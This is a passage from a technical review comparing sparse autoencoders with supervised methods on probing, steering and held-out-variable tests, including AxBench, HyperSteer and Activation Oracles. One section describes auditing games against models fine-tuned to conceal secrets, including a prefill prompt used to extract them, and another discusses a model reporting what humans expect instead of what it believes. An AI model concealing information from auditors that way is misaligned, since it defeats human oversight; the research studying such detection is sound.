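TPP and SCR are noisy, but a worse problem is that they can score worse SAEs above better ones. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and built a perfect SAE from those features. With the usual setting of 10 removed features, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

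Sparse probing did much better on the artificial data. In tests on combinations of true features, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the test and on k, with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. But it has a limit that complements Marks's objection. With k = 16 and up to 1,024 training examples, probes for a single true feature were over 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can therefore be nearly perfect without a very good SAE, and even a perfect SAE may not give the best probe. Smaller label budgets might spread the scores out more, which would be another reason to report results at several sizes.

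Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable metric overall, but it still does not reliably detect the small differences that SAE developers usually care about. In a test with four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three seeds, sae-probes detected a small real difference between the variants at k = 1 and k = 5. At k = 16, a different variant scored best for each seed.

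## AxBench and its 2026 re-test

A probe only has to recognise a concept, whereas steering strengthens a direction in the model's internal vectors so that the model brings the concept into whatever it writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, and found SAEs well behind the best supervised methods at each. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) then reported that SAE features could steer Gemma-2 9B nearly as well as LoRA, one of AxBench's supervised baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen trained no new SAEs. They used labels to choose the features and tested only concepts for which they had found a good one, so their scores measure something different from AxBench's.

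### Concepts, examples and scores

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Every test concept is therefore a description of an existing SAE feature. Some are odd, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

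For each concept, the labelled data includes 72 positive examples, which GPT-4o-mini wrote by answering random instructions while working the concept into its answers. The 72 negative examples are ordinary answers from the model to be steered. The full set costs less than a cent per concept. The detection test also includes harder negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

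To steer with a direction w, Wu and colleagues add it to the internal vector:

h* = h + αw

They try 14 strengths α on ten instructions per concept, choose the best strength on five of them and report the score on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

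One feature is described as "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When Wu and colleagues strengthened it and asked for an explanation of natural selection, the model called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the diversity of the attendees. The ratings were 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. The feature may have more to do with reports of successful events than with enjoyment, in which case the inaccurate description accounts for part of the low score.

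### What labels each method had

Several methods in AxBench learn a single direction from the labelled examples. DiffMean subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, much like Makelov and colleagues' reference features. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction that detects the concept and also makes the positive answers more likely. A supervised steering vector (SSV) is trained only to make those answers more likely. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its internal vectors.

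The ordinary SAE entry uses the feature whose description became the test concept. SAE-A instead searches all features for the one whose activity best separates the 144 examples.

| Method | Labelled examples of the concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none; uses the description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 72 positive | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 72 positive | not tested | 0.615 |
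| ReFT-r1 | 144, to fit a direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 144, to fit a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | none; feature described earlier | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 144, to select a feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 144, to fit a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SSV | 72 positive, to fit a direction | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The scores are averages over the two models and four layers. Every method that steers with a direction, including the SAE, used the judge's ratings of 70 answers per concept to set the steering strength. The table does not include these ratings.

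SAE-A uses labels only to select among the SAE's existing features, yet it closes about 90% of the detection gap between the SAE and DiffMean. For most concepts, the SAE seems to have had a feature that tracked the examples well, but a different feature had the matching description. The result is less impressive given that a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.914 on the same data. Still, the SAE's score of 0.695 is a poor measure of what its features can detect.

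Selecting features with labels did not improve steering, as SAE-A scores slightly below the ordinary SAE. Fitting a direction directly to labels does not guarantee good steering either. The probe and DiffMean had the same 144 examples and were equally good at detection, but DiffMean's steering score is more than twice the probe's. The probe and SSV both steer worse than the SAE. Wu and colleagues had found SSV hard to steer with at a fixed length, so they let its length vary, which they did not do for the other learned directions. SSV still scored lowest.

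Apart from prompting, the methods well ahead of the SAE all trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept. In the test, GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the concept is present. DAS has a similar advantage in MIB, where its training resembles the test, though SSV's results show that this resemblance isn't enough by itself. DiffMean, which isn't trained to produce text, is only 0.074 points ahead of the SAE and beats it on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

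Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 6 to 144 on ten concepts and found that scores levelled off once a method had enough, so ReFT-r1 doesn't depend on having all 144. They attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor steering results to Neuronpedia's feature descriptions, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Choosing features by their output

A feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B that is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a feature for "hair" at layer 22, however, produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

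Their output score separates such features without any labelled examples. They first find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most when they apply the model's output layer straight to it. Then they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature greatly strengthened, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

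P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without it. It is 0.81 for the "hair" feature and about 0.000005 for the "primary" one.

Arad and colleagues applied this filter to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2 9B and reported a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE scores. However, they also had to rerun the benchmark with newly sampled instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their unfiltered scores show how much of the improvement came from the rerun:

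| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The rerun alone, before any filtering, accounts for about three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 and a bit under a third at layer 20. Arad and colleagues also compare their SAE scores with the original scores of the supervised methods, which they didn't rerun. The filtered SAE beats ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401 at layer 31, but the new judge and instructions might have raised ReFT-r1's score as well.

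More importantly for the comparison, when the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the test, because each AxBench concept belongs to one feature. The SAE's filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the supervised averages cover all 500. In a random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60%.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a filter in a better way, by plotting the average score against the share of concepts kept. It uses the same generated answers throughout, so a new judge or new instructions can't affect the result. The test covers 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, where the unfiltered score is 0.140. The paper also proposes a new filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. The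 area under the new filter's curve is 23.2% larger than without a filter and 30.5% larger than with the output score, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232/1.305 ≈ 0.94).

That doesn't refute Arad and colleagues, who used the larger model and saw their largest gain at layer 20 with a strict threshold. An average over all thresholds can hide such a gain. The benefit of the output score evidently depends on the model and the threshold. Filters based on other signals can also work. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) selected features by a measure of token confidence and raised the average for Gemma-2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289.

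### Naming features with Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the Neuronpedia descriptions with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, which covered subjects from cooking to physics. A question about baseball, for example, might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb". The researchers ran Gemma-2 9B on each post and its comments and recorded the share of tokens on which each SAE feature was active. A feature counted as predicting the tag if that share exceeded a threshold τ.

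They then score every pair of feature and tag with a calibrated F1. The ordinary F1 combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) into one number, but it depends on how common the tag is. The calibrated version reweights the false positives as if every tag occurred in the same share π₀ of posts:

F1ᶜ = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

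Here π is the tag's real share of posts. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, which makes false positives very costly.

In an invented example, a tag appears on 100 of 10,000 posts, so w is about 10. Feature A is active on 80 tagged posts and 20 others, while feature B is active on 40 tagged posts and one other. A has the higher ordinary F1, 0.80 to 0.57, but B has the higher calibrated F1, 0.53 to 0.42. The penalty on false positives suits tags because people often leave out a post's secondary topics, and a high threshold on activity picks out posts that are mainly about the concept.

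Jørgensen and Hansen then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, drop features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 tag-feature pairs with the highest calibrated F1. The last step is very selective. The SAEs have about 131,000 features, so a forum with 200 eligible tags would have about 26 million possible pairs.

For each remaining pair, they generated answers to 20 instructions at 20 strengths. They repeatedly chose a strength using 15 of the instructions and scored it on the other five. This required ratings of 400 answers per pair, in addition to the tags. They also tuned π₀ and the minimum number of posts by hand to raise the judge's concept ratings, but only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums provide a cleaner test.

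### How close the new scores come

Jørgensen and Hansen plot their steering scores but don't list the values. For several forums, the SAE features perform about as well as LoRA did in the original AxBench, where it scored 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. This is a very large improvement over the SAE scores in AxBench, which were 0.191 and 0.140 at those layers.

Prompting still has a clearly higher overall score, but most of its lead over SAE features disappears on the concept rating alone. Steering therefore loses mainly on fluency and relevance. With its "China" feature strengthened, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The answer got the top rating for the concept but zero for relevance, which made its overall score zero. With the "alcohol" feature strengthened, the model correctly answered a question about how to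 say "good evening" in French, then advised drinking responsibly. That answer scored 1.5 overall.

The judge also makes mistakes. With a feature labelled "training", the model drew a house made of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge scored the concept as absent. Jørgensen and Hansen had students rate some answers, and the students generally gave higher scores than the judge on some of the ratings. The trial was small, though, and gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method.

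The result also doesn't extend to every model. The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1 8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs.

### Which changes raised the score

Jørgensen and Hansen present their result as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. AxBench already chose a strength for each concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features, and suggest that choosing one for each feature was among their own changes. On this point, they changed only the number of instructions used for tuning, which is larger, and the set of strengths tested.

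Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the SAEs, though all of them come from Gemma Scope. AxBench used layers 20 and 31, and the re-test used sparser SAEs at layers 17 and 32. To control for many of these differences, they drew 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions and steered with those features. The scores were largely consistent with those in AxBench, so the new test procedure doesn't explain much of the improvement by itself.

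| Change from AxBench | Evidence | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| More tuning of the strength | random features still score about as low as before | small |
| Fixing a feature's value instead of adding its direction | in AxBench, this lowered the SAE's average from 0.165 to 0.088 | probably none |
| Sparser SAEs | denser SAEs steer about as well | small |
| Output-score filter | removing it lowers scores modestly | modest |
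| Features selected with tags | selected features beat random ones when both keep their Neuronpedia descriptions | real, but of unclear size |
| Tags instead of descriptions | prompting improves as well | can't be separated from the choice of concepts |
| Only the 50 best pairs per forum | no test on a fixed list of tags | unknown |

The comparison using Neuronpedia descriptions is the most informative of these. Even with those older descriptions and without the output-score filter, the pipeline finds features that steer better, so better descriptions can't explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen only for when they are active would also influence the output so well.

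This is even more surprising because SAE-A also chose features by their activity on labelled examples, yet gained nothing in steering. One possible reason is that thousands of real posts might identify a feature better than 144 synthetic answers. Another is that SAE-A had to return a feature for each of the 500 concepts, even when none fitted well, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop a tag if no feature matched it.

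### Concepts chosen after the features

Dropping the poorly matched tags changes what the average measures. Suppose there are 100 tags, and an SAE has a good feature for 40 of them. Imagine that the methods score as follows:

| | 40 tags with a good feature | Other 60 tags | All 100 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

LoRA is better on both groups. But if the SAE's score on its 40 tags is compared with LoRA's score on all 100, the SAE seems to win by 0.70 to 0.60. The re-test has the same structure, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't train LoRA on their own tags.

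LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags, which are mostly simple topics such as "dinosaur" or "formula-1". Prompting scored clearly higher on them than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. That should also help a method trained on examples of those labels, though by an unknown amount. "On par with LoRA" therefore refers to LoRA's score on a harder set of concepts.

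AxBench also took its concepts from descriptions of features the SAEs had already learned. Every concept therefore had a candidate SAE feature, but the description could be wrong. When it was, the supervised methods still trained on the concept as described, while the SAE steered towards something else. AxBench thus penalises the SAE for bad descriptions, and the re-test removes those concepts along with any others that the SAE handles badly.

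The re-test is better evidence on whether a well-identified SAE feature can steer a model. It shows fairly convincingly that many can, at least in Gemma-2 9B, and that AxBench's low scores understate how well they do it. It doesn't measure how often the SAE has a usable feature for a given concept, which also matters to someone who has a particular concept in mind. A fair comparison would fix the list of tags before anyone looks at the features, treat a missing feature as a failure, and train LoRA, ReFT-r1 and DiffMean on the same tagged posts. It would also count the tags and the judge's ratings used at every stage, as with the probes.

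### Prompting as a baseline

Prompting has the highest steering score in AxBench and uses no labelled examples of the concept. GPT-4o-mini is given a description of the concept and writes an instruction to include it in every answer, optionally with an example or two. Wu and colleagues put this instruction before the user's request. Prompting doesn't require access to the steered model's internal vectors or tuning a steering strength.

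Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, prompting's average score rises from 0.71 to 1.07, while the SAE's stays at about 0.16 to 0.17. The gap grows from 0.55 to 0.91 points because prompting benefits from a model that follows instructions better, not because the SAE features got worse at steering.

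Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A user who wants a chatbot to mention baseball can rely on training that is already done, so any steering method meant for that job should have to beat a prompt. But the prompting score provides very little evidence about whether SAE features are good units of the model's internal state, because a prompt doesn't identify any part of that state. DiffMean is a more useful comparison for that purpose, since it also adds a single direction to the same vector.

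Prompting also requires a concept that someone can put into words and a model that will comply. Wu and colleagues mention jailbreaks as a weakness of control by prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for practical use. They value it mainly as a check on a feature's label. If strengthening the "dinosaur" feature makes the model propose dinosaur-themed names for a channel about graduate school applications, the label probably isn't just an accident of the posts used to find it.

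## Testing on variables for which no method had labels

In MIB and AxBench, the supervised methods trained on labels for the same variables and concepts they were tested on. Testing on a held-out variable, one for which no method had labels, would remove this advantage. However, many tests that researchers call held-out withhold only prompts or names, and most supervised methods can't be applied to a variable they have no labels for.

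### New prompts, new cities and new attributes

Huang and colleagues built two held-out tests into RAVEL, neither of which withholds an attribute. One uses new prompts about cities from the training data, and the other uses prompts from training about new cities. MIB's private test, which uses unseen names, resembles the test on new cities.

Their probes for a city's country and latitude were both 100% accurate on new prompts. On new cities, accuracy fell to 78% for country and 18% for latitude. A probe can pass the test on new prompts by memorising where each city is, but to do well on new cities it has to find something that cities in the same country have in common.

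Suppose researchers train DAS on labels for country and language. DAS then has directions for country, which they can test on new prompts or new cities, but it has none for continent, because ordinary DAS learns separate directions for each variable. An SAE learns its features without labels for any attribute, so only a test on continent removes the advantage that DAS got from its labels.

Even then, some information can leak, because a city's country determines its continent. Someone with country labels can convert them to continent labels, such as Japan to Asia, and train DAS on the result. The directions learned for country might also work for continent without retraining. When Huang and colleagues swapped the features that DAS had learned for any city attribute, the continent and time zone tended to change as well.

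If the test counts only how often the continent changes, the country directions could score 100%. A test on a held-out variable should therefore include prompts about the training variables. If these make up half the test, their score could fall to 50%.

Language reveals less about the continent than country does. One way to measure the leak is to ask how often the best guess from the training variable would be right. Here is a small example with eight cities:

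| Language | Cities | Best guess of the continent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Madrid, Bogotá, Lima | South America | 2 of 3 |
| French | Paris, Dakar | Europe or Africa | 1 of 2 |
| English | London, Lagos | Europe or Africa | 1 of 2 |
| Japanese | Tokyo | Asia | 1 of 1 |

Guessing a city's continent from its language is right for five of the eight cities. Always guessing Europe is right for three, and guessing from the country is right for all eight. Continent is therefore a much weaker test of a method trained on country than of one trained only on language.

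### Supervised methods that accept a description

A supervised method can only take part in such a test if it can produce directions for a variable it hasn't trained on. One approach is to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a description d of a variable and outputs the directions U:

U = g_θ(d)

Training adjusts the hypernetwork's weights θ to minimise the total loss over many variables X, each with its own description and labels:

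Σ_X L( g_θ(d_X); labels for X )

At test time, the hypernetwork receives only the description of the new variable. An SAE can be tested under similar conditions if a person or a language model picks the feature whose description best fits the variable.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, built a hypernetwork of this kind for RAVEL. It reads a phrase such as "the country of a city", along with Llama3-8B's internal vectors for the two inputs. It then chooses which tokens to intervene on and adapts a shared set of 128 directions to the attribute:

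R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

The rows of R′ are the shared directions, I is the identity matrix, and v is a vector that the hypernetwork computes from the description and the inputs. The formula reflects all the shared directions in a mirror perpendicular to v, which keeps them at right angles to one another.

HyperDAS could accept a description of a new attribute, but Sun and colleagues tested it only on new prompts for attributes it was trained on. Their results therefore don't measure how well it handles new variables. HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity and 80.7 with one for all types. A version of DAS also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged scored 76.0.

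HyperDAS also learned a shortcut that gave the right answer without finding the target attribute. When the base prompt asked for the country but the target was the latitude, the hypernetwork could detect the mismatch and learned to change nothing. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute. A test on new variables would need the same precaution.

HyperSteer, a related method for steering, did face new concepts. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a hypernetwork on about 16,000 of AxBench's concept descriptions, with 72 example answers for each, and withheld another 500 descriptions for testing. These are the steering scores, on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2:

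| Method | Examples of the test concepts in training | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, familiar concepts | yes | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new concepts | no | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer with one fixed vector per concept, new concepts | no | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1, familiar concepts | yes | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| SAE, familiar concepts | no | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Prompting, new concepts | no | 0.762 | 1.091 |

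Prompting scored slightly higher on the new concepts than on the familiar ones, so HyperSteer's lower score on new concepts probably isn't because they were harder.

Sun and colleagues could have tested the SAE on the new concepts by steering with the feature behind each description. They write that prompting was the only AxBench baseline they could also test on these concepts, but that limit applies only to methods that must train on each concept. The SAE would probably have scored about the same as on the familiar concepts, since it had no labelled examples of those either.

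The fixed-vector version of HyperSteer is the fairest comparison with the SAE, because the full version adjusts its vector to each prompt, using a hypernetwork about as large as Gemma-2 2B. The fixed-vector version still scored more than twice as high as the SAE in the smaller model and more than three times as high in the larger one. Missing labels for the test concept therefore can't fully explain why the SAE steers badly in AxBench.

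HyperSteer was still trained on about 1.15 million example answers for other concepts. As in AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote these answers and judged the test. Sun and colleagues got worse results when they trained it on Gemma's own answers instead. They suspect that Gemma's answers were lower quality or that the judge gives higher scores to text from its own model. Some of what HyperSteer carries over to new concepts may therefore be a style that the judge scores highly.

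It is also unclear how new the withheld concepts were. All the descriptions came from the same public collection of SAE features, and Sun and colleagues don't report how similar the withheld descriptions are to the training ones. One description in a small held-out set is "references to legal terminology and concepts related to law and justice", and very likely at least one of the 16,000 training descriptions also concerned the law.

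The score on new concepts rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts. This could mean that the hypernetwork was learning a general skill, or that a larger training set was more likely to contain a near-copy of each test concept. Plotting each test concept's score against its similarity to the closest training concept would help distinguish these explanations.

### Activation Oracles

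Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about internal vectors. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded vector v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can take vectors from different layers without further adjustment. The oracle is meant to output a variable's value rather than find directions for it.

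It learns from about a million examples of three tasks:

| Training task | Examples | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the instructions given to an assistant | 64,000 | synthetic conversations |
| Yes-or-no questions on seven datasets, including truth, sentiment, gender and verb tense | 336,000 | the datasets' labels |
| Predicting the words before or after a passage | 600,000 | the text itself |

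Training on the prediction task, which needs no labels, also helped with the other questions. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on a mix containing 60% text prediction did better on most measures than one trained only on the other two tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for something a model won't reveal. The models had been fine-tuned to keep secrets, and the oracles had trained only on vectors from the models before this fine-tuning. The earlier results come from a study by Cywiński and colleagues, who tried SAEs, other tools that read internal vectors, and methods that use only prompts.

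| Secret | Closest training task | Oracle | Best earlier tool that reads internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word the model hints at but never says | predicting nearby words | 21% | 4%, logit lens |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | questions about instructions | 59% | 52%, logit lens |
| The user's gender | gender classification | higher than the earlier tool | an SAE-based method |

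The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an internal vector to see which words that vector would make most likely. It beat the SAE-based tools on the first two secrets, so the oracle beat them too. But the best prompting method, which had the model continue a message beginning with words such as "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three secrets.

Some of these variables were newer to the oracle than others. It had trained on many gender labels, but only for the original model, not the fine-tuned one tested here. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions reached 91% on the user's gender with its best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Training on the gender dataset may therefore not be necessary, but choosing the learning rate by these scores uses labels from the test.

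The oracle's lead on the encoded instruction is also rather small, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, helped it by first extracting the relevant phrase from its answers. The clearest improvement is on the secret word, though at 21% the oracle was still usually wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing a new variable by fine-tuning models on biographies of 100 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food or board game. They gave each model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about the person. Oracles for the three open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

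This test has no good ceiling because often only three to five people share a given answer, too few to train a probe. An earlier study with a similar dataset had enough examples, but its probes reached only 25%. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not store the facts in an easily read form. The test included no SAE, so it can't show which approach is better at finding such facts.

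In another test, the oracle tied with a tool that steers a model until it is close to incoherent. An investigator used each to find out what kind of bad advice a model had been trained on, and both averaged 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general topic. The steering tool needed tuning over about 100 sampled answers for each task, while the oracle used one fixed question.

Results from oracles show that training a supervised method on some variables can help it read others. They don't show whether the model uses what the oracle reads, because the oracle answers in words and so provides no features to swap. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure.

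### When labels can't separate two variables

Sometimes researchers know which variable they want to find or remove but don't have labels that distinguish it from another one. Marks, Rager and colleagues proposed a method called SHIFT for this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). They tested it on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.

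The labels can't show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. Let p be +1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and let g be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Suppose that the model's internal vector contains p and a stronger gender signal cg, with c > 1. The classifier computes a score s with weights a and b, and a positive score means "professor":

s = a·p + b·cg

Since p = g throughout training, s = (a + bc)p, and any weights for which a + bc is positive classify every training example correctly. If training favors small weights, it sets b = ca, so s is proportional to p + c²g. For a female professor, p + c²g equals 1 − c², which is negative, so the classifier labels her a nurse. On a test set where profession and gender are unrelated, it would be right only half the time, and training on more biographies in which p = g wouldn't help.

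SHIFT uses a person's judgement instead of more labels:

1. Find the SAE features that influence the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at what each feature responds to and mark those that shouldn't matter, such as features for gender.
3. Set the marked features to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

In the example, removing the gender signal leaves s = a·p, which is right for everyone. Nobody had to label the biographies by gender, but a label budget should still include the person's judgements about features.

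Marks thinks that most of interpretability's value may lie in cases like this. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and more to overseeing how a model thinks when no available data isolates the relevant part of its thinking. For example, a model might report what it believes to be correct, or what it expects a human to believe. If the two agree on every question that people can check, no label can distinguish them. This differs from a test of discovery because the variable is already known.

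The evidence from Bias in Bios is weaker than it first seemed. The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a much simpler baseline, which deletes gender-related words from the biased biographies before training. The resulting classifier was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data. This result comes from a single run, and the classifier used only the embedding layer of a different model, before the model combines information from different words. Still, it shows that the task hardly requires an understanding of the model's internal concepts.

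Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had expected, and he is now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He maintains that the conceptual argument holds. Deleting words wouldn't work for a variable such as what the model expects a human to believe, because there may be no particular words to delete. Deleting words also requires someone to know about the unwanted cue in advance, whereas a person using SHIFT might notice it while reading the features.

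The earlier objection that such cases would be rare if researchers collected better data is convincing for gender in biographies. Someone could find biographies of male nurses, or label gender from the pronouns, so labels are missing only because the experiment rules them out. The objection is less convincing for a model's beliefs on questions that no human can check. Researchers could train on easier questions where they know people are often wrong, but they would have to assume the result carries over to the harder ones.

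A better test of SHIFT would use an unwanted cue that isn't tied to particular words and would reserve labels that separate the two variables for scoring. It would also compare SHIFT with the best result someone could get by putting the same effort into data.

### A protocol for held-out variables

The procedure below combines parts of published tests. As a whole it is an illustration, not an existing benchmark.

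1. Fix the list of variables before training or examining any features, and write a description of each. Jørgensen and Hansen's Stack Exchange tags, including those without a good SAE feature, would be a better source than an SAE's own feature descriptions.
2. Split the variables by how much they reveal about one another. Put closely related variables, such as country and continent, on the same side for the main test. A second test can separate them on purpose, to measure how much a supervised method gains from related labels.
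3. Train all the methods and then freeze them. The supervised ones may use any labels for the training variables. Any automatic descriptions of SAE features must also be final before anyone reveals the test variables.
4. Give every method the description of each test variable and the same small set of labelled examples, for instance 0, 4, 16 or 64. All selection, fitting and tuning for that variable must use these examples.

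With no labels, a hypernetwork can propose directions from the variable's description, and an SAE can use its best-matching feature. Given the same few labeled examples, DBM can select among SAE features or neurons, the hypernetwork can adjust its proposed directions, and ordinary DAS can learn directions from scratch. If DAS needs 64 examples to reach a score that the SAE reaches with 16, the SAE's training has saved 48 labels for that variable.

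| Part of the protocol | Published example | What the illustration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Variables fixed in advance | RAVEL's attributes | a much longer list, independent of any SAE |
| Held-out variables | HyperSteer's 500 concepts; seven classification datasets withheld from the oracles | a split based on measured relatedness |
| Frozen methods | oracles applied unchanged to fine-tuned models | supervised and unsupervised methods frozen at the same point |
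| Equal small label sets | Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, with 2 to 1,024 examples | the same limits for methods that swap features |

RAVEL alone is probably too small for this. It has 23 attributes, and withholding the six for cities would leave 17 to train on. HyperSteer learned from thousands of concepts and was still improving, so a hypernetwork trained on 17 attributes might fail for lack of variety. The protocol needs hundreds or thousands of variables, each with enough labelled examples to score the methods reliably.

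## Finding concepts that predict an outcome

A test on held-out variables still requires someone to list the variables first. A researcher who wants to know why some headlines get more clicks may have no such list, because the task is to find the relevant concepts. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are most useful for such tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues revised the argument in *Position* (2026) for a machine learning conference.

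They distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. In probing and steering, someone names a concept and the method has to detect or induce it. The negative results from sparse probing and AxBench concern these tasks. In discovery, the method has to return concepts that nobody specified. "Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but an editor might not know that it predicts clicks.

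In the 2026 version, Peng and colleagues are more cautious about known concepts. They write that SAEs may be useful there too, and cite the work on choosing steering features by their output. In a new section on alternative views, they consider the objection that the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts, so success at discovery wouldn't justify more SAE research. They reply that many fields have important questions about unknown concepts. They also concede that some researchers may find their distinction between known and unknown concepts too strong an explanation of the earlier results.

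Their best argument is that a feature can lead to the right hypothesis even if it detects the concept poorly, for example by missing half of the headlines that express surprise. Once researchers have found a concept through a feature, they can label the texts for that concept directly. This doesn't help with concepts for which the SAE has no feature, since researchers won't find them this way.

One of Peng and colleagues' two main examples is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues mention no competing method for this task, so the example is evidence that such features can lead to discoveries, but not that they do so better than other methods. The other example, on predicting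 outcomes from text, does include competing methods. The same five researchers wrote that study and the position paper.

### From headlines to hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs. It works on text embeddings, vectors of 1,536 numbers that each summarise a whole text. Its features therefore describe a collection of texts, and the method does not show how a language model uses those features.

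1. Train a top-k SAE on the embeddings of the training texts, without labels.
2. Select the 20 features that best predict the outcome.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a feature is highly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask which concept separates them. Do this three times and keep the description that best matches the feature on 200 other texts.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether these marks predict the outcome.

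For the selection step, write y for the outcomes and Z for the table of feature activities, with one row for each of the N texts. The method finds weights β that minimise

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust λ until 20 nonzero weights remain. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use logistic regression with the same penalty.

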